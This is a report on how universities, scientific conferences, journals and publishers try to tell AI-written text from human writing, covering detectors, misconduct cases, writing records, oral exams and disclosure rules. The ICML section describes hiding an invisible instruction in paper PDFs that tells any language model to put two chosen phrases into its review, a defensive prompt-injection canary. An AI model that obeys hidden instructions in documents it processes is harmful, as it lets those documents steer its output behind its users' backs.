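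Tang and colleagues found that a detector's performance also depends on whether it is used to identify the source of the first draft or of the final wording. On a collection of edited and unedited texts, their detector's AUROC was 89% for whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft, but 66% for whether the final wording came from a person or a machine. The same score could mislead both a professor who wants to know who did the thinking and an editor who wants to know who chose the words.

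### Human readers and general-purpose models

People can learn to recognise AI-generated text by its style. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had readers judge 300 articles, including some disguised to avoid detection. The majority vote of five frequent chatbot users was wrong on only one article, better than most of the software in the test. Readers with little experience of chatbots did hardly better than chance. Five expert readers spending five minutes each, at the health magazine editor's rate of $40 an hour, would cost about $17 an article.

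Professional experience with the genre doesn't replace this skill. In the admissions study, officers rated how likely essays were to be AI-generated, with an AUROC of 0.70. The study used GPTZero's labels as ground truth, so this figure partly measures agreement with a detector. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays that officers thought were probably AI-generated.

General-purpose chatbots have recently caught up with the specialist products. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts in Desai and colleagues' collection. Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. At Pangram's standard price of 5 cents per 100 words, checking the 10,000 submissions in the earlier examples would cost about $3,760, assuming documents of average length. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is about as accurate as Carbon, would cost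 about $270.

Chatbots also give reasons, but some of the reasons are bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it showed it was older than language models. When it used this argument on texts that expressed human ideas in AI prose, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

The same prompt can also name the person who wrote a text. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. A magazine could use this to test whether a submission sounds like the well-known professor whose name is on it. It wouldn't help with a student or a first-time author, because accuracy depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Opus 5.5 named the right person less than 2% of the time for writers it labeled as unknown.

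## Universities: detection scores, writing records and supervised exams

Universities took up style detectors quickly because they were added to a tool universities already used. In April 2023 Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities run on student essays, added an estimate of how much of each paper AI had written. When a plagiarism checker flags a sentence, the teacher can open the source and show both texts at a hearing. AI text has no source to match, as Goldbach (2026) points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, so a detector gives the teacher a number but no way to check it.

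### Vanderbilt's calculation

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's AI detector after four months. Its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) explains that, at Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1%, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt submitted to Turnitin in 2022.

The estimate is fair for 2022, when humans wrote nearly all student papers, although a teacher may look at a flagged paper and take no action. Better detectors now exist. At an error rate of about 0.03%, the upper limit from the largest test of Pangram, the figure would be some 23 papers. But a lower error rate doesn't answer two other objections from Vanderbilt, that Turnitin didn't explain how its tool reached a verdict and that other detectors would send students' work to companies with unknown privacy policies.

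### Six thousand cases in Australia

Australian Catholic University (ACU) kept the detector until March 2025. In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reported for the broadcaster ABC that internal documents showed nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said ACU had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation and that AI use accounted for about half of confirmed breaches.

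These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else, so ACU can't have confirmed more than about 1,200 breaches in total. With 1,500 referrals dismissed, more than 3,000 must have ended some other way. Perhaps the leaked total is too high, or many students received a lesser finding. The figures also don't give the detector's false positive rate, because ACU hasn't said how many honest papers it checked.

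The effects of the accusations on students are clearer. One nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. A paramedic student, whose essay the detector had rated 84% AI, submitted dozens of pages of evidence. When he asked the university for more evidence, it sent him his own essay again without the highlighting. ACU officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, but Broadley said this practice has ended.

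ACU had a rule that should have prevented this. In *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, it told staff to be extremely cautious with scores under 20% and to refer a case only with very strong independent evidence. Broadley said the university immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin alone, but Bergin's documents indicate that it regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. Even if Broadley is right, the investigations had already harmed some students by the time ACU dismissed their cases.

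### What the ombudsman and the courts decided

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education. In July 2025 it published summaries of six complaints about AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

In one case from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework. The university called the student to a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work, without sharing any of its evidence beforehand. The examiners tested the student's knowledge but never asked how the student had written the coursework, and the university gave it zero. The OIA upheld the student's complaint.

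Another panel recorded that a student had admitted to using AI for translation and paraphrasing, but the transcript showed that the student had described looking up synonyms on Google. Under its procedures, the university should have asked for notes and drafts, but it hadn't. The OIA partly upheld that complaint but accepted a separate finding that someone else had helped the student too much. In a third case, a university that had penalised a student with autism reconsidered and found no misconduct. The same software had wrongly flagged another of the student's essays before.

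The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) hasn't ruled out detector evidence. Under its *Casework note*, the university should share any detector report, weigh it against other evidence and ask for notes and drafts. The university has to prove misconduct on the balance of probability (more likely than not), and the student doesn't have to disprove it. The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had told examiners about undeclared AI use in a dissertation. The OIA adds that few students bring such complaints and that its data can't show how much AI use universities miss.

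In the United States, Orion Newby's family went to court over an essay he wrote in his first year at Adelphi University in New York. Newby, who has learning and neurological disabilities, wrote it with a tutor from Adelphi's own support programme. Newsday reports that Turnitin rated it 100% AI-generated and that his professor wrote that it lacked the voice of Newby or any college student. Two other detectors rated it human. The sanction was a plagiarism workshop, but a second offence could have led to expulsion. The official who found against Newby also decided his appeal. In January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. His mother said the family had spent six figures on legal costs.

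The ruling was mainly about procedure. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student Accused of AI* (2026) explains that Adelphi had ignored the contrary results and broken its own promises of an adviser and a meaningful hearing. The contrary results were not strong evidence either, because a student could run an essay through ten detectors and submit only the reports that cleared it.

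Universities have won cases too. Archer Law's *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* describes a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled after a faculty panel suspected he had used AI in his exam essays. A state appeals court upheld the expulsion. Ali's *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* reports that a Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references. *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a tally of US cases by the commercial site GradPilot, counts one clear student win, two wins for schools and three pending cases. GradPilot found no ruling that a detector was unlawful.

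### Why guidance rejects the score as sole evidence

The University of Kentucky's teaching centre advises against any use of AI detectors in assessment, and the university has no licence for one. It warns that staff may treat a percentage as fact, that a detector can't distinguish a paragraph a student generated from one a chatbot only tidied, and that a culture of suspicion harms teaching. It also discourages instructors from hiding instructions in assignments to catch students who paste them into a chatbot. The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* calls a Turnitin result "information, not an indictment". *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) lists other universities that have dropped Turnitin's detector, including UCLA, Waterloo and Curtin.

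In theory, a detection score alone could meet the OIA's standard of proof. If one essay in ten is AI-generated, a flag from the detector used earlier, which catches 80% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, is right 90% of the time. But a university that punished every flagged student would punish one who hadn't used AI for every nine who had, and some of those nine might have been allowed to use it.

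Permitted AI use is now common. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026), which discusses Turnitin data on Australian submissions, cautions that a high score may reflect use that the student disclosed. A positive result from a watermark detector, which universities can apply to use, may also reflect disclosed use.

The usual remedy is to require other evidence besides the detection score, which helps more if that evidence is independent of the score. Adelphi had a Turnitin score and a professor who thought the prose didn't sound like a student's, but both were judgements about style, so both could wrongly flag an unusual or heavily tutored writer. An invented reference is better evidence because anyone can check whether the source exists, though the student may still have an explanation. In a complaint that a university settled, the student blamed muddled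 notes for the false references and produced the real sources and earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university hadn't shown why it found this unpersuasive.

An article on Newcastle University's blog argues that an AI-detection flag biases the whole investigation, because investigators who know about it interpret all the other evidence in light of it. This can happen in a viva, where a nervous student who can't recall an essay written three months ago may look guilty to an examiner who has just read "84% AI".

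### Why some universities keep their detector

Some universities still offer Turnitin's detector as part of a review by teaching staff. APSU's *Generative AI Resources* tells staff to use it alongside direct conversation with students, and cites privacy and accessibility as reasons to prefer Turnitin to other products. SUNY New Paltz's *Faculty* page advises against outside tools and adds that Turnitin specialises in student writing. The argument for an official detector is reasonable, since a teacher without one can paste essays into any free website.

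Another argument for detectors is deterrence. Jim Samuel of Rutgers University told Newsday that certainty about AI use is rarely possible, but that letting students believe they can get top grades with AI would be very counterproductive. Detectors can also catch students who submit chatbot text unchanged, but they often miss those who disguise it. Penalties therefore fall mainly on careless cheats and, less often, on honest students.

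Students can still be called to account for a detection score at a university that says it doesn't use the detector as definitive proof. The University of Melbourne says this, but UMSU, its student union, describes a hearing at which a student was asked only why their writing might have come up as AI-generated. An honest student can't answer that question, because only the detector's maker knows how it reached its score. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

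### Markers without a detector

When a university switches off its detector, markers have to spot AI text themselves, and they are not good at it. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested this in an experiment published in 2024. They submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to take-home online exams in five psychology modules, under the names of invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, raised no concern about 94% of the AI answers and on average gave them marks about half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. The AI answers had no such advantage in one final-year module.

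The experiment covered one department and used a model that is now several generations old. Some of the real students may also have used AI, which would make the comparison less clear. Still, it is the best kind of evidence on this point, because the markers were grading as they normally would.

In November 2026 the Office for Students, which regulates England's universities, and the charity Advance HE published broader research drawing on 244 staff and 91 students. Goldbach quotes its conclusion that students can complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with AI and little engagement, sometimes in minutes. The conclusion comes from discussions and interviews, which don't measure how often students do this.

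### Writing records

A writing record shows how a student produced an essay. The simplest is the version history in Google Docs or Microsoft Word, which saves timestamped versions of a document. Grammarly Authorship, released in 2024, also identifies which text the writer typed, pasted or generated with AI, and can replay the writing session. With Turnitin's equivalent, Clarity, students write in Turnitin's editor and teachers can review the drafting. Lagonsin (2026), in *Turnitin sees shift from AI detection to classroom use*, reports Turnitin's own finding that institutions are moving beyond detection alone.

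Goldbach argues for such records, and he has a financial interest in them because his company sells software for this purpose. A student who works on an essay for six weeks leaves behind confused drafts in which the argument collapses and gets rebuilt. Goldbach considers that process to be the learning itself, and the one thing a paraphrasing tool can't fake.

He is probably right about paraphrasing tools, but a student can still read a chatbot's essay off her phone and type it in. At 40 words a minute, 1,500 words take about 38 minutes, and the record shows only typing. Typing too smoothly might give her away, so she could add a few deletions and spread the work over three evenings. Software can also type the essay, with pauses and mistakes. A writing record makes cheating slower and more tedious, which will deter some people, but it can't show where the ideas came from.

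Records can also make human writing look AI-generated. In *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, Cable, who works on AI at the University of Kent, describes drafting the article by hand, photographing her notebook and having ChatGPT transcribe the pages without changing her wording. She then moved the text between ChatGPT and a word processor while she corrected it and considered suggestions. A paste log would show large blocks of text coming from a chatbot, although she wrote the entire first draft herself. A student who drafts on paper because of dyslexia or a slow laptop would have the same problem.

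The privacy risks depend on the tool. Version history mostly stays in the student's own account until she shares it, but a full replay shows her teacher when she worked, how long she paused and every sentence she deleted. Kentucky's teaching centre warns that uploading student work to an outside company can raise issues of privacy law and intellectual property. That warning may apply to recording services as much as to detectors. The centre also says that asking students to document their process can distract them from the assignment.

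Writing records are most useful when students volunteer them in their own defence. In OIA cases, universities have lost or settled complaints because they had ignored drafts. But if universities start to expect a record from everyone, not having one will count against students, who will again have to prove their innocence.

### Oral examinations

An oral examination tests whether a student understands the work she submitted. A student who submitted the essay on a stroke drug might have to explain why the trial used a placebo and what would change if half the patients had dropped out. She will struggle if she pasted the essay from a chatbot without reading it, but she may do well if she studied it carefully. The examiner would then know that she understands the topic, but not who wrote the essay.

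Students forget details of their work over time, and the OIA says examiners should normally allow for how long ago they did it. Goldbach objects that oral exams favour people who think fast and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. Oral exams are also likely to disadvantage shy students and those working in a second language.

Staff time is the main obstacle to replacing the take-home essay. In the comments under the article, Aformeziem agreed with a reader that every credible alternative takes more staff time per student. The table gives rough figures for a class of 200, assuming that each essay or exam script takes 20 minutes to mark. It leaves out the time needed to set questions and find rooms.

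| Assessment | Staff hours for 200 students |
|---|---|
| Take-home essay | 67 |
| Essay, plus a 5-minute conversation with one teacher | 83 |
| Essay, plus a 20-minute viva with two examiners for a random tenth of the class | 80 |
| Supervised written exam, with five invigilators for 2.5 hours | 79 |
| 20-minute oral exam with two examiners instead of an essay | 133 |

Replacing essays with full oral exams would double the workload, but a short conversation or a random sample would add only about a quarter or a fifth. Sampling is more effective than the odds for a single essay suggest, because students submit many essays. If each essay has a one-in-ten chance of a viva, a student who has AI write eight essays has a 57% chance of a viva on at least one of them. Random selection also avoids the problem of the tainted investigation, because an invitation to a viva isn't an accusation.

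An AI examiner could cut the cost further. James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, told Newsday that AI tools can now assess spoken answers in real time and ask follow-up questions. He thinks this makes it nearly impossible for students to use AI to generate their answers. That seems too optimistic for exams taken at home, where a student could have another AI listen and supply replies.

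### Supervised exams and the two-lane model

A supervised exam tests what a student can do without a chatbot, but it doesn't show who or what wrote her essays. The result depends on what she has learned, so she can pass after using AI for all her coursework or fail after writing every word herself. The exam also restores much of what makes checking easy in a computer network, because the university knows who is taking it and controls what she can use to write her answers.

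Several universities supervise some assessments and allow AI in others. The University of Sydney's "two-lane" system has secure assessments, which students take under supervision, and open ones, in which they may use AI. Danny Liu, who helped design it, told Bergin that the university wants to verify whether students are learning, not whether they are cheating. The University of Bath has a similar model. According to *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), every assessment there must either take place in a closed environment without AI or assume that students will use it. This ends bans on AI in take-home essays, which nobody could enforce.

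Australia's regulator, TEQSA, advises universities on assessment but leaves the choice of approach to them. Its 2025 advice, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, describes securing assessment at chosen points across a whole degree, in every subject, or through a mix of the two. In a degree of 24 subjects, securing every subject means at least 24 supervised assessments, while the degree-wide approach might need six. Under the degree-wide approach, however, a student who fails one of the six may already have passed several subjects without verification.

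England's regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), has favoured exams more strongly. According to McVitty's *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (2026), the regulator's research treats AI detection as a dead end, and its guidance assumes that secure assessment will usually work best. *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the regulator urged universities to consider in-person and closed-book exams.

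Some academics objected within days. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost argued that analogue exams are a poor test of students' skills. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, replied that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework. The two-lane model is consistent with Rust's point, since students can still write long essays and get feedback on them. It only partly addresses the provost's objection, because a three-hour exam can't include six weeks of research. Universities can assess some of these skills securely in other ways, such as a presentation or a viva on a dissertation.

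A supervised exam protects the degree only if students must pass it separately. Suppose coursework counts for 60% of a module, the exam for 40%, and the pass mark is 40. A student who gets 70 for coursework written by a chatbot already has 42 marks, so she passes even with a blank exam paper.

Exam rooms are not perfectly secure either. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (November 2026) raised the misuse of wearable technology as well as AI in coursework. Ofqual regulates school exams in England, but wearable devices such as smart glasses work just as well in university exams.

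Supervised exams are also harder for some students than others. Disabled students may need extra time, a separate room or a computer, and distance learners need somewhere to sit the exam. Fleming and Harrison-Graves say that assessment must be accessible and inclusive as well as valid. They add that AI tools help some disabled students and some whose first language isn't English, and a closed exam takes those tools away. Money is also short. Aformeziem writes that 43% of English universities forecast deficits, and McVitty says that most of the staff redesigning assessment have little to spend on it.

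## Scientific conferences and journals

A journal can't watch an author in another country write, as a university can watch a student in an exam room. It also has less reason to, since it mainly needs to know whether a paper is correct and new. Publishers have still put much of their effort into finding out whether a person or AI wrote the text. Most ask authors whether they used AI, some run detectors, and one conference hid a test in the papers it sent to reviewers. Another conference has largely stopped trying to find out and makes authors explain their papers on video.

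### Asking authors to disclose

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires authors who submit to its journals to disclose their use of AI. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale, who both work for the publisher, ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewers' comments that ten AACR journals received from 2021 to 2024. As a control, they used the months before ChatGPT, when the detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%). In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewers' comments. In *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, Price (2025) identifies the detector as Pangram's, quoting Nature's news report on the study.

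AACR then analysed 7,177 manuscripts submitted between January and June 2025. Pangram flagged 36% of the abstracts, but authors disclosed AI use for only 9% of submissions. Even if all the submissions with disclosures had flagged abstracts, about 1,900 others were flagged without a disclosure. At the false positive rate from the control period, at most about 16 of the roughly 2,600 flags would be wrong, so detector error explains almost none of the gap.

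Confusion about the rule may explain some of the undeclared AI use. The detector couldn't distinguish abstracts that a model had written from scratch from those a model had translated or edited. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have AI text in their papers, which suggests that many authors wanted help with their English. Some may not have thought this worth declaring.

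The pattern extends beyond cancer research. The Scientist reports on a study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University, who compared journals with and without AI policies and found that most articles showing signs of AI use did not disclose it, whatever the journal's policy. Physics World reports that 70% of journals have AI policies, most of which require disclosure, but only 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed the use of AI writing tools.

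Banning AI did not work much better. When AACR's journals prohibited reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023, the number of flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter and then resumed its rise. (Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, but their own two numbers make it 26%.)

### What is a disclosure for?

Publishers differ on what authors must disclose about their use of AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computing research, no longer requires authors to disclose that AI helped them write. *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) explains that authors must still disclose AI use in the research itself, for example in code, data or figures, and that every named author is responsible for the entire paper. The *JCI* and *JCI Insight*, two medical journals, now ask for an AI statement in every paper they publish. Jackson, Williams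 and colleagues (2026) write in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* that the statement must name the tools and what they were used for, and they promise no "penalty" for using AI.

Promising authors that AI use won't count against them removes one reason to lie, but then why ask about it? Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, puts this question to STOC, the ACM's leading conference on the theory of computing. He imagines four levels of use, from proofreading to a paper in which AI supplied both the questions and the answers, and understands that none would count against a submission. He can't see what a referee should do with the information, since referees should look for errors in every paper anyway.

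Referees have limited time and could spend more of it on papers where a model did most of the work. But the extra scrutiny would reward authors who play down their use of AI. Fortnow (2026) expects the same problem in hiring. In *How Will We Judge?*, he writes that once departments use disclosures to judge researchers, people will word them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, still wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure, and thinks authors should treat it as part of their research. In his own disclosure, he states that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, recall words from their definitions and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. A careful reader could use that statement to decide which parts to check. But disclosure only works if the author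 is honest, and the AACR figures suggest that most authors who use AI don't disclose it.

### ICLR 2026 and its reviewers

Publishers can also look for AI text themselves. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, posts its submissions and reviews online. In November 2025 several authors complained that chatbots had written the reviews of their papers, and the researcher Graham Neubig offered a reward to anyone who would measure the problem.

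*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes how Pangram took up the offer by downloading all the reviews and running its EditLens model on them. EditLens sorts texts into five classes: fully human, three degrees of AI editing, and fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Of the papers, 61% were mostly human-written, and 9% had more than half of their text flagged as AI.

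Emi's company sells the detector, but he did run a control. EditLens classified none of ICLR's reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited, so false alarms on purely human reviews can account for at most a handful of the 15,899 flagged reviews. The control doesn't measure how often EditLens mistakes a reviewer's own opinions, polished by a chatbot, for a fully generated review, because the reviews from 2022 contain no AI editing. That error matters because ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, and only a review written wholesale by AI was a likely breach.

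Emi offers indirect evidence that reviewers used chatbots to judge papers as well as to write the reviews. Papers got higher scores from reviews that contained more AI-generated text, whereas reviewers who used AI only for wording should score papers like everyone else. The correlation could also arise because reviewers who put in little effort both use chatbots and give generous scores.

ICLR responded within days, saying it would use detectors only to point area chairs, the researchers who oversee a group of papers, towards suspicious texts. It would punish people only if a chair found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. According to ICLR's later retrospective, the organisers ran two detectors on all reviews and emailed area chairs about those that both classed as entirely AI-generated. Chairs treated this as one sign of a poor review, much like a very short review.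 ICLR removes reviewers from its pool if chairs repeatedly flag them for low quality.

The organisers reasoned that detectors make mistakes and that a reviewer who had help with the writing might still have judged the paper well. A false flag gave an area chair some extra reading and had almost no effect on the reviewer. However, an author whose paper received a chatbot's review had no assurance that anyone would discard that review.

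### ICML 2026 and the hidden phrases

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a test that doesn't depend on style. Its community disagreed about AI in reviewing, so it wrote two policies for 2026. Policy A forbade language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine.

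Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the conference's organisers, explain how they caught people who broke the agreement:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random.
3. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
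4. They searched the reviews for the phrases.
5. A person inspected every match, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden instruction.

The search found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

The heaviest penalty was the rejection of papers. According to ICML's account of its review process, every submission must have a nominated "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's papers in return. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected all 497 papers they represented, about 2% of submissions. ICML had warned reviewers in its *LLM Policy* that a breach could lead to the rejection of their own submissions.

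With a penalty this severe, false accusations matter a great deal, and this method is much less likely to produce them than a style detector. If an honest review happens to contain ten of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that ICML had drawn two of those ten for that paper is about one in 320 million. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging any review under Policy A at 0.0001. A style detector with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would have about a 63% chance of at least one false accusation over 10,000 reviews. Because ICML draws the phrases at random, reviewers who write stiff or simple English also run no extra risk.

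However, the test misses many cases. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in trials, but a reviewer could delete it or reword the output, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The organisers say they may have caught only the most careless cases. They report that the 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, so the share among reviewers who had promised not to use AI must be higher. The method will probably catch fewer people next time, now that reviewers know to look for a hidden instruction.

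ICML tested the origin of the reviews because the reviewers had made a promise about origin, and it did not claim that the flagged reviews were bad. That promise also makes hidden instructions easier to defend here than in student assignments. The harder objection to answer is that co-authors had a paper rejected because of someone else's review. Making a whole team liable gives its members a reason to pick a conscientious reviewer, but it punishes people who broke no rule. Area chairs also had to find replacements for the deleted reviews.

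### Invented references

ICLR was stricter about references that don't exist. Its software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software often made mistakes, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign paper into English, so at least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references before ICLR rejected it. Authors could also appeal. ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions without full review for violations of all kinds, and it attributes the high number partly to invented references.

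This checks only a narrow part of the content. A real reference may not support the sentence it follows, and an author can run the same software before submitting.

Ordinary peer review doesn't reliably catch false references. In January 2026, GPTZero reported about 100 of them in some 50 papers that NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had accepted for 2025. Those papers were about 1% of the total accepted, and each had passed several reviewers. NeurIPS replied that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. That is true, but a false reference does show that nobody checked it, so a reader may reasonably wonder whether other parts of the paper also went unchecked.

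arXiv, the site where many scientists post papers before peer review, acts on that suspicion. If a submission contains clear proof that its authors did not check a model's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user, they face a one-year ban. After that, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will post them. This is a responsibility rule, so arXiv doesn't need to establish how much of the paper a model wrote. Judges reason in much the same way about invented case citations.

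### STOC 2027: can the author explain the paper?

Checking for invented references catches only careless use of AI. STOC begins the explanation of its 2027 rules with a newer problem, that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Even if the resulting paper is correct, its author can't answer questions about it at the conference, and the committee can't properly discuss a flood of such papers.

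STOC therefore lets everyone, including reviewers, use AI and expects them to say how they used it. The 99-member programme committee voted for the other rules as experiments. The table compares the committee's reasons with the comments in Lance Fortnow's blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

| Rule | Committee's reason | Fortnow's comment |
|---|---|---|
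| At most five submissions per author | Keeps the number of papers low enough to discuss | May hurt students whose supervisor is on many papers |
| Authors' names on submissions | Authors should stand behind their work, and conflicts of interest are easier to avoid | Agrees |
| Public submissions | Discourages rushed drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality | Some authors may hold papers back |
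| A 20–30 minute video by an author | Shows that the authors understand the result | Adds useful friction, but may hurt non-native speakers of English and worsen unconscious bias |

STOC began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2023 but now shows them again. Reviewers may be kinder to a weak paper by a famous author, and the committee accepts that risk so that it can hold authors accountable.

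STOC counts a paper as withdrawn if it has no video by 16 November. At least one author must appear on screen and give the talk, and AI may help with the slides but not present them. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

An author who understands a paper can record a talk on it in a few hours, while someone who generated five papers from prompts would have to learn all five. An author could memorise a script written by a model, but Fortnow thinks viewers would easily notice. He also thinks faking the whole video is too expensive for now, though that may soon change. If an author studies the script until she can explain the proof, STOC has what it wanted, as an examiner would in a viva.

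The videos would also take up reviewers' time. At 25 minutes each, watching them for 1,665 papers would take about 690 hours, or seven hours per committee member. The committee suggests using them particularly when reviewers suspect that the authors don't understand their paper, so suspicion about a paper's origin still decides which authors get a closer look.

The limit of five has not visibly slowed the growth in submissions. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in early November, against about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600. Some papers may have dropped out at the video deadline two weeks later, and there might have been even more submissions without the rules. But STOC's submissions doubled, while those to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%. Submissions to ICLR rose from about 20,000 to 60,000.

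Reviewers still have to check whether a theorem is true, because none of STOC's rules does so. Fortnow notes that recent models have become much better at checking proofs. Publishing under the authors' names adds some protection, because anyone can then find an error and see whose it is. As with any rule that holds authors responsible, this does little to deter a stranger with nothing to lose.

The pressure to submit so many papers comes largely from the departments that hire and promote researchers. Fortnow repeats a saying that deans can't read but they can count. A group of theory faculty has asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, which would leave the candidate little to gain from a fourth. Committees could still consider any number of earlier works. The group also asked them to test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate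 understands the work, for example in a talk at the blackboard.

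## Book publishers and newsrooms

A fiction publisher can't ask an author to explain a proof, as a conference can, or look up a novel's claims, so if it cares whether a person wrote a book, it has to rely on an origin check or the author's word. In March 2026 Hachette Book Group, one of the five largest publishers in the United States, cancelled a horror novel over suspected AI use. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* quotes the New York Times, which thought it was the first commercial novel that a major publisher had pulled for this reason.

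### How Hachette came to cancel *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and readers soon accused her of using AI. Hachette bought the book that summer anyway, released it in the UK in November and scheduled the US edition for spring 2026. In January a YouTube reviewer posted a 160-minute video about the book's repetitive phrasing and odd similes, and it drew over a million views.

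In *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year*, McIlroy (2026), a publishing consultant, writes that an account executive at Pangram told him about the rumours in early February. He obtained the UK edition through a friend in Austria, removed the bonus material and sent the rest to Pangram, whose detector classified 78.4% of it as AI-generated. GPTZero and Originality.ai supported that result. McIlroy took his findings to the New York Times, and a reporter there approached Hachette in mid-March.

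Hachette then cancelled the US edition and withdrew the British one. It made the decision a day after the New York Times presented its evidence, according to the Washington Times (2026), or on the same day, according to the Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*. Yet Hachette spoke of a "thorough and lengthy review". Either it had already begun to investigate the readers' complaints, or the review was short. The Guild, which represents American writers, points out that nobody outside Hachette knows what the review consisted of or whether Ballard had a chance to respond.

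All the published evidence concerns style. Readers listed repeated phrases, and the New York Times, using several detection tools, found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three. The commercial detectors also judge wording, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be. In addition, the tip came from an employee of the company that supplied the 78.4% figure. But Pangram very rarely flags prose written without AI, so AI probably had some part in the text.

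Ballard doesn't dispute that. She told the New York Times that she had not used AI to write the novel, but that someone who edited it for her had used AI without her knowledge. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that she said she was pursuing legal action. A detector can't settle who is right, because Pangram often flags human writing that a model has reworked, and a high score is therefore consistent with both Ballard's account and her critics'. But the editor would have had to rework most of the book to produce a figure of 78%.

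Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) argues that the person whose name is on the cover is responsible for what is inside. Even under that rule, the publisher has to find out where the text came from to know whether Ballard broke her promise that it was her own. arXiv, by contrast, can ban an author for an invented reference without asking who wrote the paper.

### What contracts promise and what publishers check

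Publishing contracts normally include a warranty that the work is original. The Authors Guild explains that "original" has the same meaning as in copyright law, which requires a human author. So a publisher may be able to end the contract if a book contains more than a minimal amount of undisclosed AI text.

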